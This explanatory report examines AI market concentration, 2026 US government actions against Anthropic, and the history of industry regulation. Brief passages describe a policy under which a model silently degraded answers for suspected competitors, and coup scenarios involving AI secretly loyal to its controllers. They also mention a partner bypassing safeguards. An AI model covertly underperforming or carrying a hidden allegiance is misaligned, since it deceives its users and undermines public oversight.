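Applications, which other companies build on top of models, look much more open. KPMG counted 66 new "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) in the Americas in the first quarter, many of them in AI. AI companies took almost two thirds of the world's venture funding in the third quarter, and the money went to a new group of companies as well as a few large ones, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

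But many of these start-ups rent their models from companies that could become competitors. In June OpenAI was planning to refocus ChatGPT on its coding product and on agents that carry out tasks, a field where many start-ups also work. Start-ups may also need an app store or browser to reach customers, and the owners of those have their own AI products. Apple, for example, built its latest models with Google and put them into Siri. The applications market can therefore be open even while the markets it depends on are concentrated.

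### Evidence that leads do not last

The strongest case against Amodei's view is that no developer has kept a clear lead for long. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the gap between the top two models on a popular comparison site had shrunk from 4.9 percent to 0.7 percent in a year. In June 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win business customers from Anthropic, which a company with a secure monopoly would have little reason to do.

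Followers have kept up too. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and StepFun, another Chinese developer, raised $2.5 billion. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, was seeking investment at a valuation of $30 billion, up from $4 billion in December. These companies have much less to spend than Anthropic, whose $65 billion round was nearly nine times DeepSeek's. They still compete, which suggests that copying an advance costs far less than making it.

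Open-weight models, many of them from Chinese developers, make copying easier still. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. They restrain prices, because a customer who can run a model three months behind the best on rented computers won't pay much extra for a slightly better one. The AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) between late 2022 and late 2024. Whether the spread of open-weight models also disperses power is covered in the discussion of limits on open weights.

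Epoch AI found that the top frontier developers did not use most of the world's AI compute, which leaves capacity for others. It expects their share could become much larger within a few years, so this evidence may soon be out of date.

Some people reasonably conclude from the evidence that models are becoming commodities, interchangeable products that compete mainly on price. If customers see no difference between models, competition pushes the price down towards c, the cost of serving a customer, leaving nothing to pay for the fixed cost F. Some developers must then leave the market, merge or find money elsewhere, so falling prices can be the first stage of consolidation even though they benefit customers.

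Developers can also stop releasing free models, though they can't take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded. In an earlier article that PYMNTS summarised, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that large technology companies had used openness to grow and then closed their systems to protect their dominance.

### Would a crash make the largest companies larger?

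Even if today's competition is real, it may depend on investors' willingness to lose money. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at its peak in the early 1870s spending reached $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Railroads are a good comparison for AI because they had a similar cost structure. A railroad was very expensive to build, but running one more train on it cost little, so two competing lines could cut prices until neither could pay its debts. After a bankruptcy, a stronger company could buy the track cheaply. Stronger AI companies could buy failed rivals' data centres and trained models in the same way.

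Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their AI investment from profits in other businesses, according to Fortune, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much smaller revenues and need outside capital. If the start-ups could no longer raise that capital, the obvious buyers would be the cloud companies, which already own most of the chips. In her testimony, however, West describes a growing reliance on complex and opaque financing that could put more than the start-ups at risk. John Dinsdale, the analyst behind Synergy's cloud figures, expects that many newcomers to the cloud market will struggle to make a profit and that "there will be consolidation".

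Earlier infrastructure booms left behind infrastructure whose benefits spread widely, even when its first owners did badly. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an article from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that the conditions for this are missing today because cloud companies are better able to take a share of what model developers earn. As an exception, it suggests that open-weight models could survive a bust and serve as the basis for new products.

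Leading AI companies could be replaced without the market becoming less concentrated. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* notes that many of the companies that led the early railway, telegraph and telephone industries were soon supplanted, and argues that it would be "a miracle" if all of today's largest technology companies and AI start-ups still existed in a decade or so. This is a fair warning against assuming that Nvidia or OpenAI is permanent, but if one company with 60 percent of sales replaces another with 60 percent, the concentration index doesn't change.

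I expect a crash would concentrate the industry, at least at first, but the historical booms are too few to establish this. Much would depend on merger control. Competition authorities can already block the purchase of a failing developer, so a government could prevent some of what Wheeler fears without passing any AI law.

### Who may use the strongest models?

Companies that can afford to build models also decide who may use them. In June 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos, its strongest model, off the public market while its own researchers used it. It also released the less powerful Fable, but with safeguards that stop outsiders from using it for frontier AI development.

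At first Anthropic hid those safeguards. Konwinski describes a policy that could silently degrade the model's answers when users appeared to be training competing systems. One way to train a competitor is distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model's outputs as training data for its own. Distillation helps followers stay close to leaders, so restricting it could lengthen the three-month gap. Many researchers objected that Anthropic was altering results without telling them, and it quickly changed the policy. Transformer reported that Anthropic disclosed the safeguards but left them in place.

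Anthropic said that it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode America's lead. It also had an obvious commercial reason not to help its competitors, and some observers suspected that it wanted to build a lead large enough to allow a later pause. As with support for regulation, each motive would produce the same behaviour. Transformer argues that the issue should be who gets to decide, not the motive. Konwinski similarly objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

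Both have a point, though companies routinely choose their customers, and many software licences forbid using a product to build a rival. This case differs because the product may be becoming the main tool of research in its own field. Forcing a company to sell to its competitors also has dangers, as Transformer concedes, particularly if the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Konwinski would rather create a research commons with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale compute and access to the strongest models. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest private developers.

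One company's refusal to give access to its model matters less if others offer models that are nearly as good. A researcher whom Anthropic turns away could then go to OpenAI or Google, or download an open-weight model. If every leading developer kept its best model for internal use, the researcher would have no comparable alternative. The usual measures would not reflect this, because an internal-only model has no sales and no market share. Neither would the three-month estimate for open-weight models, because it compares them only with models that outsiders can test.

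## Can AI policy concentrate power in the state?

In June 2026 Anthropic decided who could use its strongest models, and within days the US government overruled it. People who distrust governments more than companies see the government's power as the greater danger. If one company turns a researcher away, the researcher can go to another, but a government can make every company refuse.

Officials who control access to AI also gain influence over matters that have little to do with it. A developer that needs a licence for its main product has a reason not to criticise the people who issue licences. It might make its models more cautious about politics even if nobody has asked it to. For this to happen, the developer only has to believe that officials might refuse it a licence.

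Cheap AI labour would add to that influence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Suppose 10,000 companies have broken some minor rule and an agency can investigate 100 a year. If AI let the agency build a case against all 10,000, it could then prosecute only the 50 whose owners gave money to the opposition.

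### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about a worse outcome, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In 1973 the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. An AI system that replaced such an official might carry out the order.

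AI could be openly loyal to one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. AI could also be secretly loyal if someone who controlled its training built in a hidden allegiance that each generation of models passed to the next. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that surpassed human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

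Davidson and colleagues start from a projection that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent workers. A coup might not need many of them. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

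They name heads of state and military officials alongside company leaders as the people most likely to stage such a coup. A chief executive is best placed to build a secret loyalty into AI models, because the company trains them, while a head of state is better placed to demand open loyalty, because soldiers and officials already have a duty to obey. The risk is higher if there is only one leading AI project, but they think it remains serious with several, whoever runs them.

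The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than the systems of 2025 and on governments using it to replace staff. Coups are rare in mature democracies, so there is little direct evidence, and the scenarios in the paper illustrate what could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Selective enforcement is a more immediate worry because it requires neither a coup nor superhuman AI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

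Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards, including contract terms that limit how governments may use AI. They reason that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 tested this reasoning.

Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, in a dispute over warfare and mass surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reported, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk. The label treats a supplier as a possible threat to national security, and no American company had received it before. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

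Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco, federal judge Rita Lin blocked the wider ban on 27 March while the case went on. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's label. The company could therefore work with other agencies but not with the Pentagon, and defence contractors couldn't use its Claude models in their Pentagon work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three appeals judges questioned at a 19 May hearing whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth.

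Lin ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government's lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would inspect hardware. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to every developer's models.

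The Pentagon had also used a different rule, which is at issue in the Washington case, and a senior official said after the ruling that Anthropic remained a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. On 5 June, the administration had told agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology.

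The government's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that officials can use purchasing power against a company that disagrees with them. It also weakens the case for relying on contract terms as a safeguard. The government couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company for them and buy from a competitor.

### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

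The government and Anthropic disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, giving the government's account, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the technique exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

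Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's worry had some support. A member of the House of Lords said that Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways round the safeguards before launch, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. But the order targeted only Anthropic's models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the danger was the reason. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

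**Legal basis.** Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. It had often sent such letters to companies that sell chip technology to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to all foreign nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

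The harder question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. The "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers, and never see the model's parameters. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce could reply that users might copy the model's abilities through distillation. A *Harvard Law Review* piece argues that this reply is weak, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover software in the form that computers run.

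*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped develop a cyberweapon. He doubts that this could justify a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's safeguards didn't work. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many legislators thought the law didn't already cover it.

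On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of trusted companies and agencies to use Mythos (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

Congress and the courts had little time to act. On 18 June a bipartisan group in the House wrote to Commerce to demand the legal and technical basis for the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, asked a federal court to strike down the order, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none had needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

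### How allies responded

The order also gave the US government power over people who can't vote in American elections. The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British government lobbied for an exemption for a weekend, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reported.

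Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the House of Lords questioned a minister about the order on 16 June. One peer said that the White House had gone from no AI regulation to "100% control". The minister pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, split between a £500 million fund for AI companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan. Lord Tarassenko argued that Britain should train its own public model, which he thought would cost millions rather than billions of pounds. The minister preferred to make Britain indispensable in particular technologies, such as AI chips.

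These responses would spread power between countries, since a British model would remain available if Washington cut off access again. Within Britain, however, they would give the government a larger role in AI. Another peer wanted the AI Security Institute to have legal power to delay or prevent launches, but the minister did not accept this.

### Requests without orders

Governments can also influence AI companies without issuing an order. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June, reportedly because the government asked it to. A request that a company has agreed to follow is much harder to challenge in court than an order.

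The Trump administration had made a more general request on 2 June, when an executive order asked AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The administration reportedly shortened the period from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House. A company with lobbyists in Washington may be able to soften such a request, but a small company that depends on government contracts might find it hard to refuse one.

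Secret requests would be even harder to check. Suppose a model found a flaw in widely used encryption, and an intelligence agency asked the developer to stop the research and tell nobody else. There would be a good reason for secrecy, since criminals could use the same flaw. But the agency would know about it before most of the people who rely on the encryption. If the developer agreed to the request, a court would have no order to review.

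### Would an AI law give officials less discretion?

The events of 2026 are strong evidence that the government can have substantial power over AI even if Congress passes no AI law, contrary to what opponents of regulation often assume. The Pentagon and Commerce both acted under existing powers. Even Sacks, who warned in August against centralising AI, had explained the June order as a last resort.

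Older powers may also leave officials with more discretion than a new law would. A statute could specify what makes a model too dangerous, who must test it, how long officials may take and where the developer can appeal. Commerce's letter to Anthropic came without warning, and no published standard let other developers judge whether their own models were at risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but one-off private directives like this one. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

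Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed a similar power, which would let the government block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. His company then objected that the June order met none of the conditions it had set for such a power. This fits Amodei's claim that the content of rules matters more than their number, though he would probably favour a process he had helped design.

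One good objection is that a new law usually adds to old powers instead of replacing them. Unless Congress also narrowed export law, a Commerce secretary who disliked the result of a careful safety review could still use that law to block the model immediately by letter. The new law would limit officials' discretion only if it were the sole way to block a model on safety grounds, or if it made officials meet the same standard whichever power they used.

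The other objection is that weak legal authority can restrain officials. Commerce backed down after 18 days, and doubts about whether it could win in court may have contributed, along with the damage to American AI companies. A clear statute would make a bad decision easier to defend and perhaps longer-lasting. It could also create a permanent agency with staff and a budget. The effects of release approval on smaller developers are a separate problem.

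A law with criteria and appeals would probably have made the June order harder to issue, provided that it closed off the export route. The episode shows that the state can intervene in AI without an AI law, but it was short and happened under one administration, so it can't show how a statute would work in practice.

### Should governments own AI companies?

Public ownership would give the state the most direct control. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the government half of each AI company while the companies continued to operate. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, a *Guardian* article by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes a government takeover only if the two companies fail financially.

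Schneier and Sanders would divide each AI company in two. Researchers would work in something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion a year of research and development. Local or regional public bodies would run the computers, much as they run water and electricity supplies. Schneier and Sanders argue that the models could then serve the public instead of shareholders, and the laboratories could stop wasting resources on competing training runs. They cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents.

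Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would not use the companies for the public good. Another argued that if the companies failed, someone would buy the pieces without government help. But the buyer might well be a large cloud company, so the sale could increase market concentration instead.

Public ownership could also increase market concentration. If five developers have equal shares of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 2,000. If the government took over two of them and ran them as one, their combined share would be 40 percent and the HHI would rise to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. The HHI would stay at 2,000 if the two developers continued to compete with each other, but Schneier and Sanders want less competition between them.

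The Pentagon dispute suggests a more serious problem. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers, whereas the director of a public laboratory would answer to the government making the demand. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent abuse, but Congress acted slowly in June. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single national project could reduce racing between developers and protect models from theft, but they still prefer partnerships with private companies to nationalisation. They argue that one project would leave the army and the government dependent on a single supplier whose models nobody else had the expertise to check.

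### What limits the state's power?

Courts can stop an abuse even when the government invokes national security. Judge Lin blocked the ban on Anthropic 18 days after the company sued, though her final ruling took more than five months. The June order lasted only 18 days, so a lawsuit was too slow to matter much. Courts would help more if the law gave developers an urgent hearing, before or soon after an order took effect, and required officials to show a judge their evidence.

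**Legislatures** can question officials and change the law. The House questioned officials in June and July, after the order had taken effect. Its bill on remote access would settle whether using a model can be an export, but it would do so by giving Commerce clearer authority. Congress could limit that authority, for example by having orders expire unless it votes to renew them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature should approve the appointment and removal of senior leaders of a national AI project.

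Favouritism is easier to detect when the government publishes its criteria. If Commerce had published a test for dangerous hacking ability, outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would fail it too. Some details would have to stay secret, since precise descriptions of weaknesses could help attackers, but independent testers with security clearance could check those.

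Having several agencies involved makes abuse harder only if they have to agree. If the Pentagon, Commerce and a technical body had to approve an order together, each would have a chance to object. In 2026 the agencies acted separately, so Anthropic faced a blacklist from one and an export ban from another. Adding an AI regulator without requiring agreement would give officials one more way to pressure a company.

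## What happened when other industries were regulated and deregulated?

American officials have before now decided who could enter an industry. For forty years a federal board chose which airlines could fly where, and for even longer a federal commission chose which trucking companies could carry freight between states. Congress ended or loosened most of these controls around 1980. Those industries have decades of records, while AI laws are too new to have shown their long-run effects.

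### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled entry, fares, subsidies and mergers. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, write that officials and airline executives in the Depression were equally eager to replace the "chaos" of the market with government coordination.

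Existing airlines kept their routes automatically. A newcomer had to prove that the "public convenience and necessity" called for its service, and the CAB applied this test so strictly that no new national airline entered for the next forty years. Mergers cut the sixteen original national airlines to eleven, although traffic grew 14 to 16 percent a year. The CAB licensed local airlines to serve small towns but kept them off most main routes, and in 1978 they still carried less than 10 percent of traffic.

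The CAB also protected airlines from each other by requiring any airline that wanted to fly a rival's route to show that it wouldn't harm the rival. In 1958, 23 of the hundred busiest routes were effectively monopolies and another 57 had only two significant airlines. A route that two airlines share equally scores 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), half as much as a monopoly.

After the Second World War, more than 150 small airlines got round the rules by using an exemption for irregular flights. They introduced coach class when the established airlines sold only first-class seats. The most successful, North American Airlines, in effect ran a scheduled service and outgrew some of the smaller national airlines. In 1955 the CAB revoked its right to fly. The exemption had helped small companies until one of them became a serious competitor, and AI laws that rely on exempting small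 developers may have the same weakness.

Fares were high. The CAB usually rejected discounts because they disadvantaged competitors. It had no power over flights within a single state, so its fares could be compared with those in California. In 1965 the legal scholar Michael Levine noted that the cheapest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco in the same type of aircraft. The Californian cities are only 59 miles closer together. The economist Theodore Keeler later estimated that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above long-run competitive costs.

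This did not make the airlines rich. They couldn't compete on price, so they added flights to take passengers from each other, and the planes flew emptier. If a flight with 100 seats costs $5,000, the cost per passenger is about $70 with 71 passengers and $100 with 50. Planes in California's unregulated market were more than 71 percent full in the early 1960s, while the national average under the CAB had fallen below 50 percent by the early 1970s. When the CAB raised fares to restore profits, airlines added still more flights.

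Most of the harm from entry control therefore didn't show up in the protected companies' profits. Passengers paid for empty seats. Two of the CAB's own economists, Kaplan and Graham, wrote in 1982 that the agency often awarded routes without trying to find out which airline could serve them most cheaply.

### Trucking and medicines

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which had regulated railroads since 1887, gained similar power over trucking in 1935. It let existing companies keep their business but required newcomers to show a public need, and existing companies could object to newcomers' applications.

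Trucking companies kept more of the gains from regulation than airlines did. Nancy Rose, who co-wrote the airline study, estimated that regulation was worth about 15 percent of revenue to companies that combined small shipments from many customers. Workers received part of it in higher wages. After Congress eased entry in 1980, the number of licensed interstate companies rose from about 18,000 to about 40,000 in ten years. This is one of the clearest examples of a licensing rule keeping competitors out, perhaps because someone with one truck can start a trucking business. Starting a frontier AI company costs far more, so removing a licence requirement would matter much less there.

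Drug regulation had a different purpose. Since 1938, companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress also required companies to show that a medicine worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

Sam Peltzman studied the law's effects in 1973. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many they would have introduced without the law and attributed the whole decline to it.

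There were other possible explanations. The thalidomide disaster could have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law, and the research boom of the 1950s might have used up the easier discoveries. The number of important new drugs also might not have fallen at all. Comparing countries can help, because a shortage of easy discoveries would affect other countries too. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* reviewed such comparisons alongside Peltzman's study.

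*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) used the trend in British research productivity to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the FDA's rules. American companies with smaller research budgets suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. Those with the largest budgets apparently gained from regulation. Their research became slightly less productive, but they faced fewer competing drugs, and the extra sales more than made up for the loss.

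This is the best historical evidence for the claim that safety rules can help large companies against small ones, and the effect doesn't require a captured regulator. The evidence fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, since the largest companies came out ahead although the rules cost them money too. Britain was an imperfect control because it tightened its own drug rules during the 1960s. The study also provides little evidence on whether patients were better off. Some of the drugs that disappeared would not have worked, and the law was meant to keep those off the market.

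### Airlines after 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control over airline routes and fares, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated them, closed in 1985. At first, new airlines entered the market, as supporters of deregulation had hoped. Twenty-three airlines had permission to fly scheduled jets before the act, and 47 more had joined them by 1984.

Most of the newcomers soon failed or merged. Forty-eight airlines left the industry between 1984 and 1987 alone. Of the newcomers that had started interstate service by 1984, only Southwest and America West were still flying thirty years later, and America West had bought USAir and taken its name. Another 18 airlines entered between 1993 and 1995, and just two lasted through 2012. Six of the original 23 airlines survived to the end of 2011, and together they carried 59 percent of domestic traffic.

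Borenstein and Rose also measured concentration on individual routes. On the 10,000-point scale, the average fell from about 5,500 in 1980 to 4,100 in 1986, then rose to about 4,600 between 2008 and 2011. The later figure was still below the 1980 level, but a study ending in 1986 would have found a larger decline.

Four airlines now dominate. Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Airline Activity* gives these shares of the domestic market for the year to July 2026, with the points that each adds to the index:

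| Airline | Share | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 17.9% | 320 |
| American | 17.7% | 313 |
| United | 17.2% | 296 |
| Southwest | 17.1% | 292 |
| Alaska | 7.1% | 50 |
| JetBlue | 4.6% | 21 |

The four largest airlines together hold about 70 percent of the market. Rose (2026) put their share at roughly three-quarters in *Airline consolidation now rules the skies. Has it been good for passengers?*, a report for the broadcaster NPR. The number of airlines with scheduled service fell from 82 to 78 over the year.

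The six airlines in the table contribute about 1,290 points to the national index, and the smaller ones can't add more than about 85. That puts the index below 1,400, well short of the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Yet the average route scored 4,600 when Borenstein and Rose last measured it. Passengers can only choose between airlines that fly their route, so the route figure better reflects their options. An AI index that counts every developer could mislead in the same way if a hospital, for example, can use only two of them.

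Deregulation's effect on fares is harder to judge. Adjusted for inflation, airlines' revenue per passenger mile fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978, about the same as the 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. Borenstein and Rose therefore compared actual fares in 2011 with those given by the CAB's formula, which the Department of Transportation still updates. Actual fares were 26 percent lower, which would have saved passengers about $31 billion that year.

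The formula assumes that planes are 55 percent full, however, and in 2011 they were 83 percent full, so each flight carried 51 percent more passengers than the formula allows for. If 80 percent of a flight's cost stays the same however many people are on board, the formula fare should fall to this fraction of its old level:

0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1.51 = 0.73

That 27 percent reduction eliminates the saving. But the correction probably makes regulation look better than it was, because the CAB's high fares were one reason the planes were so empty. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that the CAB would never have changed its methods. Passengers as a whole most likely gained, but by much less than $31 billion.

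The gains were also uneven. Nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the CAB's formula would have charged them. Fares were higher at airports that one airline dominated, and much lower on routes where a low-cost airline competed. Southwest, the best-known low-cost airline, started by flying only within Texas, which kept it outside the CAB's authority. The other three of today's four largest airlines received their original routes from the government in 1939.

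Deregulation was only one reason the airline industry became concentrated again. Airlines built hubs, large airports where passengers change planes, and few airports can support more than one airline's hub. Frequent-flyer schemes gave passengers a reason to stay with the airline that served the most destinations from home. The government also allowed a wave of mergers in the mid-1980s, when antitrust officials believed that the threat of new competitors would keep fares down. Borenstein and Rose conclude that such policies strengthened an existing tendency towards concentration, though economists still debate how much of it was inevitable.

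### Railroads, radio and the telephone monopoly

Railroads show that prices can fall while concentration rises. By the 1970s many American railroads were bankrupt or close to it, having lost traffic to trucks on publicly built highways. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let them set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. The Interstate Commerce Commission could still limit rates where a railroad faced no effective competition.

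Studies by the Department of Transportation found that railroad costs and prices halved within ten years. The railroads' trade association credits the law with a 51 percent fall in average rates. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that rates had generally declined since 1985, despite recent increases.

Over the same period, the number of large railroads fell from around forty to six. Most of that fall came from mergers, though part of it reflects a higher revenue cut-off for counting a railroad as large. Because a second track is so expensive to build, the railroad industry had no equivalent of the 47 new airlines. Railroads are therefore a closer match for frontier AI than airlines or trucking. Their history suggests that where entry is very expensive, lifting price controls can make an industry healthier without bringing in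 new competitors.

The number may soon fall again, because Union Pacific wants to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion. The merger would create the first coast-to-coast railroad under one owner. *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger* (Baratta, 2026) reports that workers, shippers and rival companies oppose the deal. Union Pacific (2026) announced that the Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the ICC, unanimously declined in September to dismiss the application without a review. So 46 years after deregulation, the government still has a large say in how concentrated the industry becomes.

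Radio is a better example for supporters of regulation, because Congress removed a limit on company size. Before 1996 no company could own more than 40 stations nationwide. The Telecommunications Act of that year abolished the national limit and let one company own up to eight stations in the largest cities, twice as many as before. Over the next six years the number of owners fell by about a third, from roughly 5,100 to 3,400, while the number of stations rose slightly. Clear Channel grew from fewer than 70 stations to about 1,200. The company, now called iHeartMedia, went through bankruptcy in 2018 and still owns more than 800.

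Listeners pay nothing for radio, so the relevant price is what advertisers pay. Advertising rates rose faster than inflation in the late 1990s, but the economy was booming and internet start-ups were spending heavily on advertising, so mergers may explain only part of the increase. The effect on ownership is much clearer, because within months companies were doing exactly what the old rule had forbidden.

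**AT&T** was a regulated monopoly. It owned most of the local telephone networks and carried nearly all long-distance calls, while federal and state regulators controlled its prices. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit in 1974, and the settlement broke up AT&T by moving its local networks to seven regional companies at the start of 1984.

The settlement also required the regional companies to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue then fell from about 90 percent to a little over half by the mid-1990s. Prices fell too, although regulators were also cutting the fees that long-distance companies paid to local networks. The rule reduced concentration because it gave competitors access to local networks they couldn't afford to build. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule requiring cloud companies or app stores to treat rival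 developers equally.

After the national telephone monopoly was split into seven regional ones, each household still had only one local telephone company, so the concentration index for each customer stayed at 10,000. The regional companies later merged, and in 2005 one of them, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

### Do regulated industries attract fewer new companies?

Any single industry may be unusual, so economists have also compared many at once. Two well-known studies use the same measure of regulation and reach opposite conclusions.

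The measure is RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the Code of Federal Regulations. A machine-learning program estimates how likely each part of the code is to concern each industry. RegData combines the two into an index of how much federal regulation applies to each industry in a given year.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, matched this index to census data for 75 broad industries from 1999 to 2013. They wanted to know whether regulation explained why new business locations had fallen from 13.7 percent of the total in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession. After allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected the whole economy in a given year, they found no significant link between regulation and the rate of startups, job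 creation or job destruction. The result was the same when they allowed up to two years for the rules to take effect. The decline had occurred in both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

The study's estimate is imprecise. It implies that doubling regulation would raise the startup rate by about half a percentage point, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly two. A one-point fall would matter because the average rate was 10.6 percent. The study shows that regulation probably wasn't the main cause of a nationwide decline, but it doesn't rule out an effect on entry.

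*The Failure of Free Entry* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019) examines where new companies appear, using Tobin's Q, the market value of an industry's companies relative to their assets. A high Q means that investors expect good profits, which should attract new companies. According to Philippon's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, this mechanism worked well from the 1960s to the late 1990s, but the number of companies has hardly responded to Q since then. The change came before the 2008 recession, so the recession can't explain it.

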